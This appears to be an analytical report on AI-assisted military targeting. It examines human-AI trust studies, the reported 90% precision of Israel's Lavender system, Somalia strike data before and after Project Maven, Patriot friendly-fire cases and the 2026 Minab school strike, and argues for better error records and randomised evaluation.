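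Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested the checklist on 177 experts, using two systems they had built. Facewise compared a person's identity photograph with a second picture and reported whether the two matched, as software at airport checkpoints does. READIT summarised and sorted news articles and reports for writers of intelligence reports. Each system had one version that gave users a lot of information relevant to the nine criteria and another that worked more like a black box.

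The experts generally scored the more informative versions higher, and those who gave a system a high score also tended to trust it. But Salehi and colleagues found that the person and the software didn't necessarily perform better together when the score was higher.

The study therefore supports using the checklist to predict trust, but it does not show that high-scoring systems deserve that trust. The same people scored the systems and reported their trust, so an expert who liked a system could have rated it higher on both. A display with more sources and better charts might persuade an officer to rely on a system without helping the officer notice its mistakes. To validate the checklist for targeting, researchers would have to show that users of high-scoring systems accept more of the right outputs and reject more of the wrong ones. The individual criteria may still be useful, since an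 officer who can see a report's source and date is more likely to notice that it is out of date.

### When a person and software work together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. This average result contradicts many commanders' assumption that a person and a program together will do better than either alone.

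The average concealed that combining people with AI improved performance where the people were better than the AI and reduced it where the AI was better. Combinations also tended to lose performance in tasks that involved making a decision, as approving a target does, while the results were better for creating content such as text. The experiments covered many different tasks and older AI systems, so they can't be used to predict the result for a particular targeting cell, but a force has good reason to measure the effect of human review instead of assuming it.

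A team can do better than its stronger partner only if it knows when to listen to the weaker one. The officer who followed the software in open ground, and followed the analyst near civilian buildings, needed separate error rates for the two settings to make that choice. An overall accuracy figure or the phrase "extensive testing" would not have shown which to follow in each setting. A review that increases the total number of errors may still reduce harm, because the wrongful strikes it prevents may matter more than the real targets it spares.

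### Why the findings differ, and what a survey leaves out

Experts can disagree about whether people trusted a system too much or too little, even in a single event. Wood blames the Vincennes's destruction of the Iranian airliner partly on overconfidence in the ship's combat system. Kahn and colleagues cite the same case as an example of algorithm aversion, because in their account the system correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected its output. Both accounts may be right, since a crew could well trust a system too much in general and still disregard one of its readings under stress.

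"Aversion" also means different things in different experiments. In the Israeli study it means approving fewer strikes when the intelligence comes from AI than from people. In the West Point study it means failing to switch to a correct AI recommendation. When Kahn and colleagues compared AI with human advisers, as the Israeli study did, they found hardly any difference. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice.

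The Israeli participants may have cared more about the source because the stakes were higher. They had to consider approving a strike that might kill civilians, and their preference for human analysts was strongest when the expected collateral damage was high. The cadets classified a picture without being told how many people would die if they were wrong. Shereshevsky cites wider research showing that people become more reluctant to rely on machines as the risks rise. A study in which people only label pictures may therefore overestimate how readily soldiers would follow AI in a strike.

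Experience matters too, but few studies cover the officers who would run a large campaign. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to learn what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features of a description at once to see which ones affect people's answers. Such a survey can identify the features officers say they care about, but it can't show whether the officers who report the most trust would miss the most errors.

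Some conditions of combat are almost impossible to reproduce in a questionnaire. In the West Point experiment, the cadets finished theirs in about 12 minutes and saw four or five AI recommendations each, of which about half were wrong. A reviewer in a targeting cell might see several hundred correct flags before a wrong one appears at the end of a long shift, and by then might have stopped looking closely. The experiment also tested only what cadets did with advice they had received, not whether they would notice a danger that the software had failed to report.

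People may also be more careful when they know that researchers are watching. One reader of Schneier's post raised this point about the Israeli study and contrasted its results with reports that operators of Lavender approved targets in as little as 20 seconds. Both the results and the reports could be accurate, because soldiers who hesitate in an experiment may approve targets quickly when commanders demand speed. Kahn and colleagues warn that standard procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The organisation would then be at fault for the resulting errors, and choosing less trusting reviewers would do little to prevent them.

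Even careful reviewers may approve far more strikes than before if the software gives them enough targets. Shereshevsky considers this a more profound risk than automation bias, though he bases it on theory, not experiments. In his illustration, a traditional process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If reviewers approved every target from the traditional process and only one in ten from the AI system, the force would still strike 1,825 targets a year instead of 100.

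## Accuracy claims and strike records from systems in use

In the war in Gaza, the Israeli system Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people as suspected militants, about twice as many as Shereshevsky's hypothetical system would find in a year. According to the same reports, the army let officers act on Lavender's lists because a check had found the system right about 90% of the time. If so, the army relied on an aggregate figure instead of examining each target.

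### The check behind Lavender

The Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published the account on 3 April 2024, and Transcend's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces it. Its sources are six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely each person resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At first it was only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. From then on, officers could adopt its lists without looking at the underlying intelligence.

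An officer called B. spent about 20 seconds on the one remaining check, confirming that the target was a man, which he could do by listening to a voice. He said he was no more than "a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The half-hour review considered earlier would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 days for 100 people working eight-hour shifts. Another source said officers didn't need to be sure about a particular target because "statistically it's fine".

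The Israeli military rejects the officers' account. It told +972 that its AI systems only assist officers, that an analyst must independently examine every target, and that there was no kill list. It told the Guardian that Lavender "is not a system", as Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports. An entry in the AI Incident Database says that in November 2023 the military acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets quickly. The two accounts partly concern different things, since the military cites its rules and the officers describe what they did. Officers could spend only 20 seconds examining a target even though the rules require an independent examination.

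*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection. It still concludes that Israel's use of AI in Gaza was more about speed than accuracy.

The officers' accounts also leave the timing unclear. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war, but the sweeping approval reportedly came about two weeks in. Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, but nobody has published how many of them the army attacked based only on Lavender's output.

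### What the 90% could mean

The staff checked people whom Lavender had selected, so the 90% is its precision, although the article calls it accuracy. Its accuracy would have been much higher. If 40,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents were fighters and Lavender marked 37,000 people, 33,300 of them correctly, it would have wrongly marked 3,700 people and missed 6,700 fighters. A spokesperson could still have truthfully said that it was about 99.5% accurate.

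This test was better than most vendors can offer in one respect, because the sample came from the list used in the actual war and so reflected how rare fighters were among the people the system assessed. But the sample was fairly small. If the staff checked 300 people and found 270 correctly identified, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 86% to 93%, which means about 2,600 to 5,200 errors among 37,000 people.

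That range assumes that the system kept working as it did during the check. But B. said that on days when targets ran out, officers attacked people with lower ratings, and that the size of the list depended on where they set the threshold. If a strict threshold marked 20,000 people with 90% precision, and a looser one added 17,000 people of whom 70% were fighters, 7,100 of the 37,000 people marked would not be fighters. Precision would fall to 81%, but officers who remembered the original check would still think it was 90%.

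The article also leaves unclear what the checkers counted as correct. It describes the 90% in one place as affiliation with Hamas and in another as membership of its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer or civil defence worker could have been affiliated with it without being a fighter. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have missed the errors it caused. If 30 of the 270 people they confirmed had been government workers rather than fighters, only 80% of the sample would have been fighters.

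The checkers may have used the same evidence as Lavender, as well as the same definition. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes occurred because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. A checker who looked up the phone's registered owner would find a Hamas member and record a correct answer, even though someone else was carrying the phone. In Wolf's terms, the system would have classified the owner correctly, but the army would have failed at identification. The sample check may never have tested identification.

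### Who else was in the house

Even a perfect list of fighters wouldn't show whether a fighter was at the place the army bombed. The officers said they usually attacked marked men at home at night, because tracking software could find them most easily there. They also said that on several occasions the man was not there. If the list was right 90% of the time and the marked man, fighter or not, was at home in 80% of strikes, 72 strikes in 100 would hit a fighter.

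The figure also excludes everyone else in the building. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The military replied that it assesses the expected harm of every attack individually and doesn't attack when that harm would be excessive. One officer, A., gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians. Suppose an air force used a list with 90% precision to bomb 100 houses, each with one marked man and ten civilians. If everyone inside died, it would kill 90 operatives and 1,010 civilians. A flawless list would save the ten wrongly marked men and the 100 people living with them, but the other 900 civilians would still die. In this example, the decision to bomb homes affects the civilian death toll far more than the system's error rate does.

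Software may also help estimate who is at home. Human Rights Watch (2024) warns that tools which infer the presence of civilians from mobile phone signals can make an occupied area look empty. Many people in Gaza had no working phone because Israel had cut the power lines and much of the telephone network was damaged. Mistaking an occupied home for an empty one could lead to a strike that kills a family, even when the system has correctly identified the man targeted next door.

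### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

People who count civilian deaths after strikes don't have to rely on the attacker's definition of a correct target. Shabibi (2026) did this for Somalia in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, using data from Airwars, which monitors civilian harm. The analysis compares the two years before December 2017 with the two years after, because Project Maven's image-recognition software reached Somalia's Baledogle airbase that month, according to Manson's book. The counts in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which repeats them from Shabibi's article and did not check Airwars' underlying records. The last row gives deaths per strike.

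| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

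The increase in the share of harmful strikes could easily be due to chance. The share rose from about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 32 of 153 (slightly more than one in five). If the underlying share had stayed the same and strikes were independent, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in four. It is therefore uncertain whether individual strikes became more dangerous to civilians, and even more uncertain whether Maven was the cause.

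### What else changed

Shabibi's article describes several other changes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The new rules were looser, officers further down the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the harm from each.

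Strike records also depend on the type of strike. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation, supported by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, that reviewed 884 air operations in four countries, including Somalia, and linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes and to attacks at night. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for protecting civilians, said it may be easier to find a target at home at night, when relatives are there too. Striking homes at night may therefore help a force identify its targets more accurately while killing more civilians, as the officers' accounts of Gaza also suggest. A fair comparison would need the hour and place of each strike in Somalia.

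Counts of the dead also depend on who collects them and which incidents they include. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the source of the data changed in the middle of the second period. On that page, from an archived version of its site, Airwars estimates that declared or likely US actions killed 91 to 167 civilians during the whole campaign since 2007. The minimums in Shabibi's analysis add up to 104 for just four of those years, which is more than Airwars' minimum for the whole campaign. He may have included strikes that Airwars was less sure were American, or Airwars may have revised its records.

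US Africa Command (AFRICOM) tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two of them credible, according to a document obtained by The Intercept (2019). The document and a former commander's remarks suggested that AFRICOM might count every man of military age killed in a strike as a combatant. Just Security describes a drone strike in October 2017, two months before Maven arrived, in which the first shot missed a suspected al-Shabaab vehicle and killed two civilians. AFRICOM maintains that everyone killed or injured belonged to or was affiliated with al-Shabaab. If Just Security's account is right, the civilians died because of a failure of aim that better image recognition wouldn't have prevented.

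The largest gap is that nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven. Shabibi notes that the number of AI-aided strikes in Iraq and Syria is classified, and Lawfare reports that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Even the military may not know, since a spokesperson said that it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If Maven contributed to only 15 of the 153 strikes and halved the chance of civilian harm in those, it would have prevented one or two harmful strikes in two years. Nobody could detect that effect in these totals, and a doubling of the chance of harm in those strikes would also be very hard to detect.

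Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of these data, but they were unlikely to show a benefit even if there was one. If Maven had halved the share of harmful strikes and nothing else had changed, a comparison of 64 strikes with 153 would have found a statistically significant drop no more than about one time in three. Other things did change, so the same table could have more than one explanation. Looser rules could have raised the share of harmful strikes from 14% to 30% before Maven brought it down to 21%, or the rules could have had no effect and Maven could have raised the share from 14% to 21%. The article says that other factors contributed and that it is almost impossible to establish the role of AI in a large enough sample of strikes.

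### The argument that AI protects civilians

According to The Conversation, advocates say AI makes targeting faster and more accurate. Asked about the Somalia analysis, a Palantir spokesperson said Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The quoted reply contains no count of strikes or casualties.

Their best evidence is indirect. Software sometimes detects things that people miss, and a force that sees more of what is around a target can avoid more of it. NGA's claim that Maven matches or beats people also supports their case, though it comes without a published test. Maven's developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so its poor results in unfamiliar terrain may not apply in Somalia. But detecting a vehicle doesn't reveal who is in it, and a force can use the same ability to find more targets. Shabibi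 considers the rise in strikes consistent with Maven's purpose, which includes finding targets and speeding up attacks.

The officer B. made a different argument for Lavender. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that "the machine did it coldly". Grief and anger distort judgement, and a program with a fixed threshold would apply the same rule to everyone on its list. But by B.'s own account, officers in Gaza lowered the threshold when commanders shouted for more targets, so angry or frightened people still decided how the software was used.

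Advocates might also object to counting total deaths, because a force that strikes more often may defeat its enemy sooner. The objection is reasonable if each strike achieves something, though total deaths still matter to the people under attack. Harm per strike is better for comparing two methods of choosing targets, while the total shows what happened when a force adopted one of them. The total can rise even as harm per strike falls. US forces would have had to cut deaths per strike by 58% to keep the minimum death toll in Somalia at 25 while carrying out 153 strikes.

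### Records for a fair comparison

Comparing these systems with human targeting requires the human error rate, which neither case provides. Before the war, Israeli officers reportedly cross-checked the evidence on each person before approving an attack on that person at home, but they did this for a few dozen senior commanders. That method may have been right more than 90% of the time for commanders and less often for unknown junior fighters. A fair test would have analysts and software assess the same kind of target.

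Forces would also need to keep a record of each target, including those they decided not to strike. It should show:

- which AI tools contributed, in which version, and with what score and threshold;
- what the reviewer checked, how long it took, and whether the reviewer changed anything;
- the rules in force, the time of day, the type of place and the munition;
- how many civilians the staff expected to be present.

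After each strike, investigators who don't know whether AI was involved should establish who died, using the same definition of a civilian every time. They should record separately whether the force chose the wrong person, missed the right one, or killed others nearby, because better image recognition might reduce the first kind of error without affecting the other two. The information now available is very uneven. In a report required by Congress, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). *US Launches a Series of Airstrikes in Somalia, Civilians Reported Killed* reports that AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty figures and its assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

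Researchers could avoid most of the problems with the Somalia comparison by running both methods at the same time under the same rules. For targets that aren't urgent, a force could randomly assign each file to a team with AI or a team without it, provided that both meet the full legal duty to verify. It could also compare the teams before anyone is attacked. Both would draw up target lists for the same district, and a third team would investigate a sample from each list without knowing who had nominated whom. This would measure both teams' precision, but not how many bystanders a strike would kill.

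Detecting a fall in the share of harmful strikes from 20% to 10%, with an 80% chance of success and at the usual significance level, requires about 200 strikes in each group. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% requires about 900 in each. Somalia had far too few strikes to detect the smaller effect. The 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign would have been more than enough if staff had recorded which ones AI helped to select and investigators had been able to find out who was killed.

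## Investigations of individual strikes

Totals like those from Somalia can't show how any one strike went wrong. Someone investigating a single strike can ask what the people involved knew, what else they could have found out and how much time they had.

### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

On 22 March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software used rules written by engineers and had not been trained on examples. Any radar track that fitted the rules appeared on the screen as a missile. The case is therefore evidence about automation and the people who rely on it, but not about machine learning.

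The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The rules for classifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Military aircraft carry equipment called IFF (identification friend or foe), which answers a coded radio signal. The Tornado's did not answer the battery because of a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in accordance with their rules of engagement.

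Other information could have saved the Tornado, which was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to base. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, though the Tornado couldn't have responded to that either if its whole IFF set had lost power. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft once its flight path changed.

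The missing IFF reply was also weaker evidence than it seemed. A missile never replies, so if friendly aircraft fail to reply once in 1,000 times, silence is 1,000 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If they fail once in ten times, it is only ten times as likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many earlier training exercises.

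The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. Largely automatic operation makes sense under heavy missile attack, when a crew that hesitates may die, but in this war friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missile attacks by more than 4,000 to one.

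### Three percentages from one war

A Patriot unit also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study of how well the system suited its operators, counts 11 engagements by American units, nine against enemy missiles and two against friendly aircraft. These counts and the 41,000 coalition sorties give three very different percentages.

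| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: enemy missiles that Patriot units engaged | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Specificity: friendly sorties they did not fire on | 40,998 of 41,000 | 99.995% |
| Precision: engagements that were against enemy missiles | 9 of 11 | 82% |

The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success, and the first two rows support that. The Army general who asked for the study behind Hawley's report considered the 18% friendly-fire rate in the third row unacceptable.

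The Board pointed out that about 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare failures could cause losses. If each sortie had a 2 in 41,000 chance of ending in such a loss, the chance of losing at least one aircraft over 41,000 sorties was about 86%. These rates are rough because some sorties never came near a battery, others passed several, and the software may have misclassified aircraft that crews decided not to shoot at. With only 11 engagements, the 95% confidence interval for the share that hit friendly aircraft runs from 2% to 52%.

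Testers could hardly have measured such a low rate per sortie before the war, because they would have needed about 61,000 flights to have a 95% chance of seeing even one mistake. But Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already shown that the software was prone to misclassifying tracks. Developers never fully fixed the problem, and the Army didn't include it in crews' training, so users went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Descriptions of those test failures would have been much more useful to a crew than a specificity of 99.995%, because they would have shown which mistake to expect.

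Knowing that the Iraqi air force was grounded could also have helped. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol argued that the crews therefore never had a reason to fire at an aircraft. A rule against doing so would not by itself have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18, because the computer had labelled both as missiles. But a crew that knew the rule and knew how easily the software mistook aircraft for missiles might have hesitated.

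### A car near a raid

The software may not have made a mistake in the Barisha strike of 2019. Maven reportedly detected the vehicle that US forces then attacked during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound. The survivor, a 35-year-old father of five named Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had finished work at an olive press and bought coffee on the way home when helicopters appeared and something hit the vehicle. His friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Shabibi writes that the raid was 300 metres away and that most American surveillance was focused on the compound.

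The US military rejected Barakat's claim. After NPR investigated the strike, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

Even a correct detection didn't help establish who was in the vehicle, because a vehicle detector flags a labourer's car as readily as a fighter's. If one car in 20 on that road carried fighters, the probability that this one did was 5% both before and after Maven flagged it. A more sensitive detector would find more cars, but the commander would still have to judge who was in each one.

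The commander had troops on the ground and good reason to fear that Islamic State fighters would come to help al-Baghdadi. An investigator would want to know whether the car was heading for the compound or passing it, where it had come from, how long anyone had watched it, and whether the troops could have blocked the road or warned the driver. The investigator would also need to know that software had found the car. Maven's role became public only years later, so NPR's reporters had no reason to ask how the detection had affected the commander.

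### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. President Trump at first blamed Iran. The research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry also found the United States responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), but the administration has not publicly accepted responsibility.

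Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to at least 175. Iranian state media reported the higher figure soon after the strike, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In April, Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician. Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed parents, teachers and rescuers, also counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, gave 168 in July.

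The school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation, says that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and that a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. But the main American target database still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

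An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

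The New York Times reported that the planners' satellite imagery was seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other dates, because a picture from about 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. Either the imagery was older than reported, or it showed the school and nobody recognised it. Newer pictures would prevent errors caused by outdated imagery, but planners might still fail to recognise a school in them.

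### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds and roughly three times the daily average for the campaign. They had longer to choose the targets, but according to The New Indian Express, negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

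There was probably still time to check each target for half an hour, since 21 people could have checked all 1,000 in three eight-hour days. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit planned targets is different from a rush during active combat, especially when the attacker has chosen when to start.

The reviewers would not have needed secret information to question the target. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites a Reuters finding that the school appeared in Iranian business listings. An internet search, a recent satellite picture or the 2019 note could each have raised enough doubt to take the site off the list until somebody examined it.

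Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, and officials told Bloomberg that confidence in its classification stayed high throughout. If the reviewers all relied on the same database entry, their agreement added no evidence that the entry was right. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September congressional hearing warned more generally that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

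American doctrine has an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It remains unclear whether anyone requested it before the attack. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign, but this describes what commanders should do and doesn't show that vetting took place. If staff did vet the target, they missed the school. A lack of vetting may explain why the error went uncorrected for so long.

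Civilian-harm specialists could have provided another check. The Public's Radio's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* explains that these teams help verify that targets are military and draw up no-strike lists that include schools. Hegseth had cut the teams' staff by about 90%, and the team at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the school. One person working three eight-hour days would have had less than a minute and a half for each of 1,000 targets.

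### Old data and reliance on Maven

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably resulted from a common human error and was unlikely to be due to new technology. Albergotti's sources also attributed the error to people, who had compiled the target list over decades. He argues that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than human analysts.

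In September, Bloomberg published an account of the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. They too described outdated data, but said some CENTCOM staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why the staff expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

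These explanations are compatible. People recorded the site's use and failed to update the entry when that use changed. If other people later skipped a check because they thought Maven had done it, their reliance on AI also contributed, even if the software worked as Palantir intended. It is unclear what they would have done without Maven. They might have examined old entries more carefully or attacked fewer targets, or they might have approved the same entry by hand, as earlier reviewers had.

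Maven's part in selecting the school is also uncertain. Officials told Bloomberg that staff fed the site into Maven with other potential targets and that it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. The Decoder says the language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, while The New York Times says Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, says humans kept the final authority. Early accounts of the building also differed. One person told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the military had identified it as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

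The full inquiry could resolve some of this. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, but that advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, and it had apparently not released a report by early December. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon called the inquiry unfinished.

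A UN-backed fact-finding mission has already found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and said that the United States failed in its duty to verify the target, Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. A White House spokeswoman replied that Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes. Just Security argues that wrongly classifying the school could not make it a lawful target, however confident the staff were. Whether a particular officer broke the law is a separate question that depends partly on what that officer could reasonably have known.

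### The figure that nobody had

Military Times mentioned Maven's reported recognition rate of 60% in connection with Minab, but nobody has reported that Maven misidentified the school in an image. Even software that recognised every tank and truck correctly would not have corrected the error in the database entry.

A different aggregate figure, the share of out-of-date entries in the target database, could have warned commanders. If staff had checked 300 randomly chosen entries and found nine sites that had since changed to civilian use, they should have expected about 30 such sites among 1,000 similar targets, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 56. This estimate would not have identified the school, but it would have made attacking the whole list without rechecking each site very hard to defend.

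At least some people knew there was a problem. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's reporting that analysts had been unable to update all the information before the attack. One source told CNN that the entry was "obviously old info". The US Government Accountability Office had also identified long-standing deficiencies in the database system in 2020. Staff who couldn't recheck every entry could have started with those that had gone longest without a confirmed observation.

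Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. To judge the tools, a commander would need to know how many of those anomalies were real errors and how many real errors the tools missed. Without those figures, staff could again assume that Maven catches mistakes that it actually misses.

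### What a single case leaves unknown

Investigators are good at finding out how an error happened. The British board examined the Tornado's wreckage and data recorder and had statements from British and American witnesses. It concluded that a reply from the encrypted IFF would have prevented the engagement, and the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. That was a sensible fix even if nobody knew how often such failures occurred, and an accuracy figure would not have led anyone to look at the cockpit warning.

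It is much harder to learn from one case how common an error is. The school may have been the only wrongly identified site among more than 1,000 targets, or one of 50 such sites. People investigated it because more than a hundred children died and a missile appeared on video. If another missile destroyed an empty civilian warehouse that day, there may be no inquiry and no record of the mistake.

Studying only failures can also make a harmless circumstance look dangerous. Suppose nine out of ten wrongful strikes involved database entries more than five years old. If 30% of all targets had such entries, old entries were about 21 times as likely as newer ones to lead to a wrongful strike. But if 90% of all targets had them, age made no difference. To tell which is true, an investigator needs to look at successful strikes too. The same applies to the Patriot crews, whose training to trust the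 system may have contributed both to the two losses and to the nine successful engagements.

Hindsight also makes the 2019 note look decisive, because everyone now knows that the analyst was right. If staff had received it before the attack, it would have been one of many remarks about many sites, and some of the others would have been wrong or unimportant. An investigator should ask how many similar warnings staff had to deal with and whether they could have checked them all. In this case they could at least have compared the note with a recent picture.

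A single case also can't show whether another method would have made fewer errors. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, where one terrible accident can turn people against a technology that causes fewer fatal accidents overall. The comparison is a fair warning against generalising from Minab. But road-safety researchers can count crashes per mile, whereas nobody has published comparable error rates for strikes planned with and without AI. The possibility that AI is safer on average is a reason to collect those figures, but it can't excuse a particular failure until someone has collected them.

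A force could get a less distorted picture by investigating a random sample of its strikes, including those that seemed to succeed. If investigators examined 50 of the first day's targets and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. They should also examine targets that staff removed from the list before launch. If one of those was another school, investigators could learn which check caught it.
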